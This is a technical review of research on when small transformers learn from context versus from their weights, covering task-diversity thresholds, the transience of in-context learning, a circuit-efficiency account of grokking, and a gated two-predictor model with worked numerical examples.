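# Theoretical models of the tradeoff between in-context and in-weights learning

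## The two strategies, the test tasks and the facts to be explained

A neural network uses in-context learning (ICL) when it makes a prediction from information in its current input, without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It uses in-weights learning (IWL) when it predicts from associations that training has stored in those weights. Large language models do both. A model can recall the capital of France from its weights, and it can also use an invented word correctly after two example sentences in the prompt, though the word appears nowhere in its training text.

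Researchers study the relation between ICL and IWL mostly in small transformers trained on synthetic data. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, alternate attention layers, which move information between the positions of a sequence, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the content of each position separately. Small transformers often learn ICL first and then replace it with IWL, while the training loss, the error that training reduces, keeps falling. Several groups have built mathematical models to predict which strategy a network adopts and when it switches.

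### One sequence, two ways to answer

A training sequence might consist of handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label. Suppose one letter has the label 7 throughout training. The context contains eight labelled drawings, one of them of this letter, and the sequence ends with a query, which is a new drawing of the same letter without a label. The network can find the earlier drawing in the context and copy its label, or it can recognize the letter and recall from training that its label is 7. An attention circuit that does the first, by finding an earlier match to the current token and copying what followed it, is called an induction head. Both strategies give the right answer, so accuracy on training sequences doesn't show which one the network used.

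*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) separates the two strategies with test sequences that each block one of them. The ICL test shows four drawings each of two characters that never occurred in training, with one character labelled 0 and the other 1 at random, so stored labels are useless. The query is one of the two characters, and chance is 1/2 because only the outputs 0 and 1 are scored. The IWL test keeps the training labels but leaves the query's class out of the context, so only recall can succeed. Chance on this test is usually 1/1,600.

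Many papers use variants of these probes. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) adds a test in which familiar items carry swapped labels. A network that copies from the context gives the swapped label, while one that recalls the label from its weights gives the old one.

Scores on both tests can mislead. Early in training, Reddy's networks merely picked one of the eight labels in the context, which raised their accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8 without any matching of items. Chan and colleagues' two-label scoring rules out that false positive. The IWL test can produce false negatives, as seen in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023). If every training sequence contains a match for the query, a test sequence without one is unfamiliar to the network, and accuracy can stay low for reasons other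 than a lack of in-weights learning. Singh and colleagues also caution that the two kinds of learning often overlap, since ICL can draw on information in the weights.

### Data that favour each strategy

Research on the tradeoff began with Chan and colleagues, who trained a 12-layer transformer on Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 character classes with 20 drawings each, and varied the statistics of the training sequences. Their idea was that natural language has properties that ordinary labelled datasets lack. Words are bursty, meaning they come in clusters, and most are rare.

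In a bursty sequence, the query's class appeared three times in the context, and so did a second class, so that the network could not succeed by giving the most frequent label. The larger the share of bursty sequences, the stronger the ICL and the weaker the IWL. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did a further increase to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. Even with the number of exposures per class held equal, the 1,600-class model was much slower to memorize, so IWL did not suffer only because the network saw each class less often.

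Chan and colleagues also tested the effect of variation within a class by comparing classes of one fixed image with classes of noisy images and classes of drawings by 20 people. Greater variation made the problem harder, yet it tended to strengthen ICL because it hampered memorization more than matching.

When all classes were equally frequent, no model kept both abilities. The two coexisted when class frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, in which the class of frequency rank $x$ appears with probability proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 1$, roughly the skew of natural language, a single network showed strong ICL and recalled the labels of the ten most common classes, but it never memorized the rare ones. ICL declined at higher exponents. Chan and colleagues note that the best exponent may well differ in other training regimes. Architecture also matters, since recurrent networks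 of matched size never performed above chance on the ICL test.

Reddy reproduced these dependencies with random vectors for items and two attention layers followed by a classifier, so they require neither images nor a deep transformer. This simpler setup made theory feasible. Chan and colleagues had also noticed that some models lost an initial leaning towards ICL during training. Singh and colleagues followed this up with the first dedicated experiment on transience, the appearance and later loss of in-context generalization during training.

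### Three families of tasks

Later theories are based on three kinds of synthetic task. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes all three in a common form. Before training, the experimenter draws a fixed pool of K tasks from a wide distribution, and all training sequences come from that pool. K is the task diversity, and the context length N is the number of examples or tokens before the query. To test the model on new tasks, the experimenter draws them from the same wide distribution.

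In the classification family, a task is a single item-label pair. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) uses K random 63-dimensional vectors as items, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Each sequence mixes many tasks, because it shows N = 100 of these pairs before repeating one of the items without its label.

In linear regression, a task is a hidden vector $w$. The network receives inputs $x_j$ with targets $y_j = w^\top x_j + \text{noise}$, using the same $w$ for every pair, and must predict the target of the next input.

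The remaining family uses random processes. The simplest is an urn with fixed probabilities of drawing each type of ball, which the network must estimate from the draws so far. A Markov chain is more complex because the probabilities for the next state depend on the current state. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on pools of 4 to 2,048 chains with ten states each, using sequences of 512 states. The networks pass through four strategies, which use either single-state or pair frequencies and either memorize or generalize.

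### The memorizing and the generalizing predictor

For each family there are two ideal predictors against which to compare a trained network. The memorizing predictor is the best one for somebody who knows that only the K training tasks occur. It computes how probable each stored task is, given the context, and averages their predictions:

$$M(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(w_k \mid s_{<i})\, f_{w_k}(s_i \mid s_{<i}).$$

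Here $s_{<i}$ is the context and $f_{w_k}$ is the prediction of task $k$. The generalizing predictor is the best one given only the distribution from which the tasks were drawn. Its formula has an integral over that distribution in place of the sum over the pool.

In regression both have a closed form. The memorizing predictor goes by the name dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error, and estimates the hidden vector as a weighted average of the stored ones:

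$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k w_k, \qquad \pi_k \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}(y_j - w_k^\top x_j)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and the weights $\pi_k$ sum to one. A stored task that fits the context badly gets almost no weight. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a pull towards zero:

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

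For an urn with $m$ types of ball, the generalizing predictor counts how often each type has been drawn. If the prior treats all urns as equally likely, the predicted probability of type $j$ after $N$ draws is (count of $j$ + 1)/($N$ + $m$). For a Markov chain, the predictor does the same calculation separately for each current state, counting the states that followed it.

The memorizing and generalizing predictors can give very different estimates, even in one-dimensional regression. Suppose the training pool holds only the slopes +1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the generalizing predictor uses a standard normal prior over slopes. The context is a single point, $x = 1$, $y = 0.4$. A line of slope +1 misses the point by 0.6, so its likelihood is proportional to $\exp(-0.36/0.5) \approx 0.487$. A line of slope −1 misses by 1.4, so its likelihood is proportional to $\exp(-1.96/0.5)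 \approx 0.020$. Normalizing gives weights of about 0.96 and 0.04, so the memorizing predictor estimates a slope of about 0.92. The generalizing predictor, which here is ridge regression, estimates 0.4/(1 + 0.25) = 0.32.

Which estimate is better depends on where the slope came from. If it came from the training pool, the mean squared error after one point at $x = 1$ is about 0.07 for the memorizing estimate and 0.20 for ridge. If it is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, the memorizing error rises to about 0.43 and the ridge error is still 0.20. A longer context does not eliminate the memorizing estimate's error on new slopes. If the true slope is 0.4, the memorizing estimate converges to +1, the nearest stored slope, while the ridge estimate converges to 0.4.

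In this example, the memorizing predictor uses the point in the context to work out which stored task is present. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes the same procedure for Markov chains. The network identifies the chain from the sequence and then retrieves its stored transition probabilities. Identifying the chain takes a shorter context than estimating the probabilities from scratch, but the weights must store all K chains. So "memorizing" and "in-weights" mean the same thing only in classification, where the query item alone is enough to recall its label. In regression and Markov tasks, a memorizing network still improves as the context grows, but this does not show that it can handle a new task.

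*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, an earlier paper by Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), shows the distinction experimentally. They made many tasks from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by randomly transforming the images and permuting the labels. With few training tasks, the network answered correctly from the start of a sequence, and examples did not improve its performance. With more, examples improved its performance, but only on tasks it had seen in training. Improvement on unseen tasks required at least $2^{13}$ = 8,192 training tasks. A study that measured only improvement within a sequence could not have distinguished the second outcome from the third.

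Researchers therefore compare the network's outputs with those of the two ideal predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues use a relative distance that is 0 when the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 when it matches the memorizing one. In the urn, regression and classification tasks, they found that networks' outputs were mostly close to those of one predictor or the other, depending on K and the amount of training.

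### The task-diversity threshold in regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) is the reference experiment on task diversity. They drew K 8-dimensional regression vectors from a standard normal distribution and trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 examples, with noise variance 0.25. The main model had 8 layers and trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences. Every sequence had new inputs and noise, so the network could memorize tasks but not whole sequences.

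With up to about $2^6$ training tasks, the network's error closely tracked that of dMMSE, and it performed very well on the training tasks but poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, the network moved towards ridge regression, doing better than dMMSE on new tasks but worse on the training tasks.

That movement looks gradual at a fixed amount of training, but the effect of further training changes sharply as K increases. Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the batch size, and separately doubled the number of steps. At moderate K, the additional sequences per task pushed the network towards memorizing the pool, as one would expect. Somewhere between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks the effect reversed, and more training on the same finite pool brought the network closer to ridge. They define the task-diversity threshold as the value of K at which this reversal occurs and trained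 networks change from memorizing to generalizing.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks above the threshold were simply undertrained, using a smaller 4-layer model whose threshold lies between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. Below the threshold, the distance to ridge fell early in training, reached a minimum and then rose as the network turned to dMMSE. The time of the minimum grew roughly as $K^{0.47}$ up to $2^{10}$ tasks, so doubling the number of tasks K delayed it by about 40%. Above the threshold, the network did not turn to dMMSE even after two million steps, and its learning curves resembled those of a network with an unlimited supply of tasks. This is decent evidence that the two regimes differ in kind, but it comes from finite runs with a decaying learning rate, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, and cannot exclude a much later turn.

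Stronger weight decay, a training penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights, lowered the threshold but worsened overall performance. Extra depth or width raised the threshold in the small model, while extra width made no difference in the large one. Raising the dimension of the problem from 8 to 16 to 32 moved the threshold from roughly $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ to $2^{16}$. The threshold thus grew much more slowly than the number of tasks needed to cover the space, which rises exponentially with dimension.

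Raventós and colleagues tested whether a network with too many tasks to store generalizes because it stores them imprecisely. They modified dMMSE by replacing each stored vector with a Gaussian cloud, choosing the width that performed best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this version, so its behavior was closer to ridge regression than to imprecise recall.

### What a theory has to explain

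Sharp thresholds also appear outside regression. Nguyen and Reddy's classification networks switched from IWL to ICL at around $10^4$ item-label pairs. In Park and colleagues' Markov task, the error on new chains dropped abruptly at about $2^6$ chains. These thresholds differ by roughly two orders of magnitude, so a theory has to explain what determines the threshold in each setting as well as why one exists.

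ICL also tends to arrive suddenly. In Reddy's experiments, accuracy rose slowly for a long time and then jumped to nearly perfect. The attention patterns of an induction head appeared at the same moment, with each token attending to the one before it in the first layer and the query attending to the correct label in the second. Park and colleagues saw a similar drop in error after about 600 training steps. Such sudden changes would be unlikely if the network gained its ability through small improvements to an imprecise memory.

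Whether a network acquires ICL also depends on its random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks that differed only in their seed at K = 9,666, close to the threshold. Some acquired ICL fairly early, others still had not when the run ended at about 450,000 iterations, and few fell in between. An average over such runs is misleading, since a mean ICL accuracy of 75% could describe a group in which half the networks are perfect and half perform at chance. Even with unlimited task diversity, where memorization is impossible, some seeds took far longer than the median to acquire ICL.

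The in-context solution can also be transient, appearing during training and later giving way to a specialized one. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, call the regression version "transient ridge" because at intermediate K the network first approaches ridge regression and then moves toward dMMSE. Park and colleagues found the same pattern with $2^7$ chains, where the error on new chains fell and later rose again, while the error on training chains did not rise again. In Nguyen and Reddy's classification networks, transience depended on a heavier weight penalty on the attention head than on the MLP. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), a theoretical study of documents generated from hidden topics, derives a similar sequence above a threshold diversity, with the in-context solution lasting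 longer as diversity increases.

These facts are puzzling because training never rewards generalization to new tasks. Carroll and colleagues explain that in regression, the dMMSE predictor approaches ridge as K grows, so ridge is nearly optimal for a large pool, but at every finite K a network can still lower its expected training loss by specializing to the pool. In the two-slope example, specializing gave a loss of 0.07, against 0.20 for ridge. It is therefore unclear why a network trained only to reduce that loss finds the generalizing solution at all. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) presents this as a paradox.

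Each of the simple explanations accounts for only part of the problem. The memorizing solution's lower loss explains why the network ends up with it, but not why the other solution came first. Carroll and colleagues observe that a preference for simple solutions explains the beginning of training, but that the network should then keep the simple solution. Limited storage could explain why a network fails to memorize a large pool, but not why, of all the imperfect solutions available, it learns the one that matches the true process behind the tasks, a question Wurgaft and colleagues emphasize.

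In classification tasks where every training sequence contains a match for the query, copying and recalling can both label every query correctly, so switching from copying to recalling need not improve accuracy. Singh and colleagues nevertheless saw this switch while the training loss was still falling. They suspected that attention never matches items perfectly and so leaves a small loss that recalling can remove, but they did not test this.

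## Transience as grokking in reverse: the circuit-efficiency account

Chan and colleagues had seen ICL fade in networks whose training data included some sequences without a match for the query. Only IWL can answer those sequences, which explains its eventual rise. In 2023, Singh and colleagues removed this need for IWL by training a transformer on data it could solve just by copying labels from the context. Every sequence was bursty, so the context always held a match for the query. The transformer could also solve the task by recalling labels from its weights, because every class kept the same label throughout training.

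### Fifty million training steps

The default network had 12 layers and an embedding dimension of 64. It was trained on 1,600 classes of 20 drawings each, with no penalty on the weights. Chan and colleagues had stopped training at 500,000 steps in this setting, when ICL looked stable, but Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. ICL accuracy peaked some time after 500,000 steps, then gradually fell until the ability was gone. Meanwhile, accuracy on the training sequences was perfect, the training loss kept falling, and accuracy on the IWL test rose slowly.

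The network was not memorizing whole sequences, since it trained on only 1.6 billion (50 million steps with 32 sequences each) out of more than $10^{27}$ possible ones. But it had ample opportunity to store the label of each individual drawing, because there were only 32,000 drawings and each served as the query about 50,000 times.

The strategy that replaces ICL need not be pure recall. Accuracy rose sooner on a variant of the IWL test in which the correct label appeared in the context beside the wrong drawing than on the standard test, so the networks were partly using the context as a list of candidate labels. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that a two-layer network ended up relying almost entirely on this mixture of recall from the weights and copying from the context.

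Transience also occurs with data other than handwritten characters. Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with word embeddings from the Llama language models, grouped into 3,200 clusters of five, and ICL peaked lower and faded faster than with the drawings. ICL never appeared with one choice of initial weights, but it was transient in every run where it did appear. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) also reports transience in a toy classification task.

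### What prolongs in-context learning

More classes gave a higher peak and a slower decline. Increasing the number of drawings per class from 10 to 15 to 20 also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. To compare the two kinds of diversity, Singh and colleagues fixed the total at 256,000 drawings and divided it into either 12,800 classes of 20 or 1,600 classes of 160. The version with more classes had the higher peak and the slower decline. They suggest this may be because each class then appears less often.

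A moderately skewed class distribution had a similar effect. With a Zipf exponent of 1, ICL peaked much later and the decline afterward was shallow. With an exponent of 2, ICL never emerged. More classes and moderate skew postponed the loss of ICL but did not prevent it.

Weight decay had a larger effect. As Singh and colleagues strengthened an L2 penalty on all the weights, ICL declined less and eventually stopped declining, at least within the length of their runs. IWL became transient instead, rising a little and then falling. Above a coefficient of 0.0001, ICL faded again, but IWL accuracy stayed at zero, so the network was over-regularized.

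### Evidence that the two strategies compete

Singh and colleagues suspected that ICL fades because the two circuits need the same limited resources, in particular the channels that carry information between layers. Networks with wider embeddings have more of these channels, and their ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly. To test whether width simply makes a network better at ICL, they also trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve. Width consistently helped the networks that could use only IWL, but not those that could use only ICL. Reduced competition is therefore a more likely explanation than better copying for why ICL lasts longer in wide networks.

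They then applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. ICL remained transient when only the attention layers were penalized, but lasted longer when the penalty was on the MLPs or the image encoder. Earlier work had located stored facts in the MLPs, so the penalty probably preserved ICL by hindering in-weights learning. This is good evidence that the two strategies interfere with each other, though it doesn't identify the resource they compete for.

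*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reported an earlier hint of this in language models. In a two-layer model, the pressure to memorize repeated text seemed to replace an induction head with a head that stored associations between words.

Competition between ICL and IWL does not by itself explain which one wins, so Singh and colleagues had to assume that training eventually favours IWL. They noted that if ICL is the more general solution, its disappearance is the opposite of grokking, and this comparison led them to try weight decay.

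### Grokking

Power and colleagues discovered grokking in 2021 in small networks trained on arithmetic. A standard example is addition modulo 113, where the network receives two numbers and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network trains on a fraction of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon answers all of those correctly while failing on the rest. If training continues, accuracy on the unseen pairs eventually rises to 100%. In one typical run, the network fitted the training set by step 200 but didn't generalize well until about step 6,000.

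In the late solution, the network represents each number as an angle, adds the angles, and reads off the answer. This algorithm handles every question, whereas memorization needs a separate entry for each one.

### Efficiency: larger outputs from smaller weights

The puzzle is why training goes on to change a network that already makes no mistakes. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the quantity that training minimizes:

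$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the correct answers. The second is weight decay, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. Even when every answer is correct, a network can lower the first term by enlarging its logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Larger logits normally require larger weights, which raise the second term, so training settles where the two effects balance.

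Suppose the network contains two circuits that both fit the training data, one memorizing and one generalizing. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). If the generalizing circuit is more efficient, strengthening it and weakening the other can reduce the penalty on the weights while keeping the logits the same. This lowers the total loss and, as a side effect, raises accuracy on unseen questions.

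A delay also requires the efficient circuit to be slower to learn. The network then memorizes first, because memorizing is quick, and shifts to the generalizing circuit as that circuit develops.

Varma and colleagues checked in a small simulation that these ingredients suffice. Two lookup tables stand in for the circuits, with adjustable strengths $w_G$ for the generalizing table and $w_M$ for the memorizing one. On the training data only the sum $w_G + w_M$ matters. A table of strength $w$ has weight norm $P\,w^{1/\kappa}$, where $P$ is its norm at strength 1 and $\kappa$ describes how fast outputs grow when all the weights grow together. If the circuits use separate weights, the penalty is proportional to

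$$P_G^2\, w_G^{2/\kappa} + P_M^2\, w_M^{2/\kappa}.$$

For $\kappa$ below 2, the cheapest way to reach a given total strength is to divide it in the ratio

$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \left(\frac{P_M}{P_G}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

For larger $\kappa$, only the efficient circuit remains. The simulation used $\kappa = 1.2$ and a memorizing table that needed twice the norm, which makes the efficient circuit $2^3 = 8$ times as strong.

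The simulation reproduced the delayed fall in test loss when the generalizing table learned more slowly than the other table. When the generalizing table was the less efficient of the two, it never grew. When the two tables learned equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss, so there was no grokking.

### The critical dataset size and ungrokking

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. The generalizing circuit already handles any new example, so the weight norm it needs stays the same as the dataset grows. The memorizing circuit needs a larger weight norm for each example it adds if it is to keep its logits equally large. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient on very small datasets and less efficient on large ones. Varma and colleagues call the dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient the critical dataset size, $D_{\text{crit}}$.

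They tested this by training networks that contained only one of the circuits. Networks trained on random labels had to memorize, because there was nothing to generalize. Networks trained on large datasets produced their logits almost entirely with the angle-adding algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce logits of a given size, while the norm the generalizing networks needed didn't change. This pattern was clear despite a lot of variation between random seeds.

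The theory also led to a new prediction: if a network that has already generalized is trained further on a subset smaller than $D_{\text{crit}}$, it should return to memorization, which is now more efficient. Varma and colleagues observed this and named it ungrokking. Test accuracy fell from perfect to almost zero over a narrow range of subset sizes. The final accuracy was nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory requires, because $\lambda$ does not affect the ratio in the formula above. They found similar results on several other arithmetic tasks.

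A single critical size is a simplification. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached 70% test accuracy, while networks that had first learned the full dataset reached that level with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concluded that initialization and training history influence which circuits a network learns.

Grokking can also occur without weight decay, which is the larger difficulty. Varma and colleagues admit that their explanation is incomplete here and speculate that gradient descent has a built-in tendency with an effect similar to that of weight decay.

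Later studies disagree about how much the norm matters. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports a smaller norm at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs with an appreciable delay. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), weight decay during only the first quarter of training worked no better than none, but the same amount applied somewhat later worked as well as weight decay throughout. This would be expected if weight decay redistributes strength between circuits that have already begun to form. However, *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm kept increasing. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the weights, which weight decay raises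 by shrinking them. The efficiency account is therefore best supported where weight decay is present, though the effective learning rate could also explain grokking there.

### Applying the argument to transience

Transience reverses the order of events in grokking, with ICL arriving quickly and IWL slowly. The efficiency argument can therefore explain a late switch to IWL only if IWL is the more efficient circuit. Weight decay should then encourage the switch, or at least not prevent it.

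Singh and colleagues found the opposite. ICL faded without weight decay and persisted with a moderate amount of it. They concluded that "the ICL circuit is a lower norm solution than the IWL circuit", which makes ICL the efficient circuit in Varma and colleagues' terms. Transience is therefore grokking in reverse only in what happens to generalization. Reversing the mechanism that explains grokking leads to an incorrect prediction about the effect of weight decay.

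Singh and colleagues inferred the lower norm from the effect of the penalty and did not measure the norm of either circuit. They wrote that regularization "may offer a path to persistent ICL", but did not attribute the fading of ICL to circuit efficiency. Varma and colleagues made that connection as a hypothesis in their discussion of related work, proposing that induction heads implement a generalizing algorithm, which weight decay favours when the dataset is large enough. This is a plausible explanation for why ICL survives under weight decay, but it does not explain the loss of ICL without weight decay, which is the phenomenon that needs explaining.

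Their speculation about gradient descent does not explain why ICL fades either. If gradient descent has a built-in bias towards efficient circuits, and ICL is the efficient one, then ICL should survive without any explicit penalty. Something else must be pushing the network towards IWL strongly enough to overcome that bias.

The effect of the number of classes gives the circuit-efficiency account only weak support. ICL lasted longer when there were more classes, as the account predicts if more classes make recall less efficient. But Singh and colleagues ran those experiments without weight decay, where the account applies least, and their own suggestion that each class appears less often explains the result just as well.

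Ungrokking is a poor analogy too, because it requires the experimenter to shrink the dataset. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) makes this distinction in studying language models that learn grammatical rules and then lose them within a single run on unchanged text. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) provides a closer parallel to transience. In that study, a network without weight decay grokked and then, after about ten million steps on the same data, lost its ability to generalize. The efficiency account did not predict that collapse either.

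The evidence on weight decay is hard to interpret because a penalty on the whole network need not affect both circuits equally. Nguyen and Reddy obtained transience by penalizing the attention head more heavily than the MLP, and Singh and colleagues' selective experiments also suggest that the effect depends on which circuit is penalized. A uniform penalty may have preserved ICL because it affected the image encoder and the MLPs more strongly, which would be compatible with several rankings of the two circuits by efficiency.

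### What the account leaves unmeasured

Ranking the circuits by efficiency would require plotting logit size against weight norm for each one, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition. No one appears to have done this for ICL and IWL, even in work from 2025 and 2026, which measures norms mainly in arithmetic tasks. Singh and colleagues trained networks on ICL-only and IWL-only data that could be used for this measurement, but they compared accuracies, not norms.

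The measurement might show that neither circuit is more efficient at every logit size. Attention always leaves a little weight on the wrong items, so a copying circuit could be efficient at moderate logits and inefficient at very large ones. Weight decay would then preserve ICL by keeping logits moderate. Without it, logits would grow until recall became more efficient. This would reconcile the efficiency account with both halves of the experiment, but it is still a conjecture.

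The account also does not explain the learning speeds it assumes. Varma and colleagues list the slow development of generalizing circuits among their unsolved puzzles, and transience requires the opposite, with ICL developing faster than IWL. The order also varies across ICL tasks. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reproduces the move from ICL to IWL on Omniglot but finds the reverse in a sine-wave regression task, where the network used IWL first and ICL much later, as in ordinary grokking.

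Without the speeds, the theory cannot predict when a switch will occur. For modular addition, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that a given network groks when its weight norm falls to a particular value, which varies by only a few percent across runs. That value depends on the strength of weight decay and the size of the problem, and nobody has established a counterpart for ICL. A counterpart seems unlikely in Singh and colleagues' default setting, which has no weight decay to bring the norm down.

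A later experiment suggests a different source for the pressure towards IWL. Singh and colleagues had conjectured in 2023 that imperfect matching leaves a small loss which recall can remove. In 2025, Singh and colleagues replaced the context's drawing of the query letter with an exact copy of the query, which makes matching easier and leaves recall as hard as before. ICL then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer network, although the weight penalty had not changed. The late advantage of IWL in the original experiment therefore seems to come much more from the errors each strategy makes than from the size of the weights it needs.

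## Choosing the strategy with the lower error on new data

If the errors of the two strategies decide which one survives, a theory needs to predict those errors. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model for predicting them. (Bryan Chan, the first author, is not the Stephanie Chan who led the 2022 experiments on Omniglot.) The model network contains two complete predictors, one in-context and one in-weights, and for each input it uses the one that does better on new data. ICL appears while the in-context predictor is more accurate, and it disappears once the network has trained on enough examples for the in-weights predictor to do better.

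### Two predictors and a gate

The input is a context of $N$ labelled items followed by a query $x$, and there are $C$ possible labels. The in-weight predictor $g$ is a table that stores a separate probability distribution over labels for each item, and it uses only the query.

The in-context predictor $h$ averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the query:

$$h(\tilde x) = \epsilon \mathbf{1} + (1 - C\epsilon)\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_l - x\rVert_A)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-\lVert x_j - x\rVert_A)}\, y_l .$$

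The predictor is a simplified induction head. $\tilde x$ is the whole sequence, and $y_l$ is the label of item $l$, written as a vector with a single 1. The matrix $A$ determines which differences between items count and how strongly. Training can adjust $A$, but its size cannot exceed $B$. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every label a minimum probability, which keeps the loss finite.

A gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 combines the two, with a separate value for every sequence:

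$$f(\tilde x) = \alpha(\tilde x)\, g(x) + (1-\alpha(\tilde x))\, h(\tilde x).$$

In the idealized version, $\alpha$ is 1 when the table's expected loss on new data is no higher than the other strategy's, and 0 otherwise.

### The error of each predictor

The table's loss can't fall below the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are. Above that minimum there is an excess loss that shrinks with $n_x$, the number of training examples in which $x$ was the query. Chan, Chen and colleagues use the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which adds half an observation to the count of every label before computing frequencies. They give its excess loss as approximately

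$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log n_x}{n_x}.$$

The formula comes from a data compression theorem. Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, show that the total excess over $n$ successive predictions is $\frac{C-1}{2}\log n$ plus a constant, and that no method has a better worst case by more than a constant. Dividing by $n$ gives the formula above, so it describes the average loss during training, including the poor early guesses. A finished table can do better, with a worst-case expected excess as low as about $(C-1)/(2n_x)$, without the logarithm, according to results that van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025) review in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*.

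The in-context predictor has a different problem. Suppose $k$ of the $N$ context labels are wrong for the query, while the other items match it exactly. Items have length at most 1, so the distance between any two is at most $2\sqrt{B}$. Even the sharpest possible attention therefore gives a wrong item at least $e^{-2\sqrt B}$ times the weight of a matching one. The appendix derives these bounds on the cross-entropy loss:

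$$\frac{k(1-C\epsilon)}{k+(N-k)e^{2\sqrt B}}+\epsilon(C-1)\;\le\;\text{loss}\;\le\;-\log\!\Big((1-C\epsilon)\frac{N-k}{N}+\epsilon\Big).$$

More training can't bring the loss below the left-hand side. The right-hand side is the loss when attention treats all items alike. If the context doesn't contain the right label, the loss is $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

The floor depends heavily on the cap $B$. As $B$ grows, attention can become arbitrarily sharp, and the floor shrinks to the small term $\epsilon(C-1)$. Singh and colleagues had suspected in 2023 that attention is imperfect, but the model assumes this rather than deriving it.

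Label noise can also limit copying. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each label is flipped with probability 0.1, independently in the context and in the answer. Copying the label of a matching example is then wrong 18% of the time, which is the probability that exactly one of the two labels was flipped, while recalling the usual label is wrong 10% of the time. If the context label and the answer are always flipped together, copying is always right and recall is still wrong 10% of the time. More training would not change which strategy has the lower error in either case.

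### A worked crossover

Take 10 classes and 8 context examples, 4 of them irrelevant, with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $B = 1$ as in the paper. The floor for the in-context predictor is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.99}{4 + 4e^{2}} + 0.009 \approx 0.127.$$

With noiseless labels the entropy is zero, so all of the table's loss is excess loss. This loss, $4.5 \log n_x / n_x$, falls to the in-context loss of 0.127 after about 185 examples of the query, and beyond that the table has the lower loss. If attention can't distinguish the items at all, the in-context loss is 0.70, and the table has the lower loss after about 19 examples.

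The finished-table rate gives a much earlier crossover, since $4.5/n_x$ falls to 0.127 at about 35 examples. A gate given both test errors would switch at that point, but one that compares accumulated losses would switch only at about 185 examples, because the table's later gains must first offset its early mistakes. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* mentions this kind of lag, which statisticians call the catch-up phenomenon.

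Both numbers are for an estimator that has to allow for every possible distribution of labels. A learner that assumed noiseless labels would need only one example, so neither number is a forecast for a real network. The calculation is more useful for showing how the crossover moves. With one irrelevant label instead of four, the floor drops to 0.028 and the accumulated-loss crossover moves to about 1,140 examples. With seven, the floor is 0.49 and the crossover is at 32 examples.

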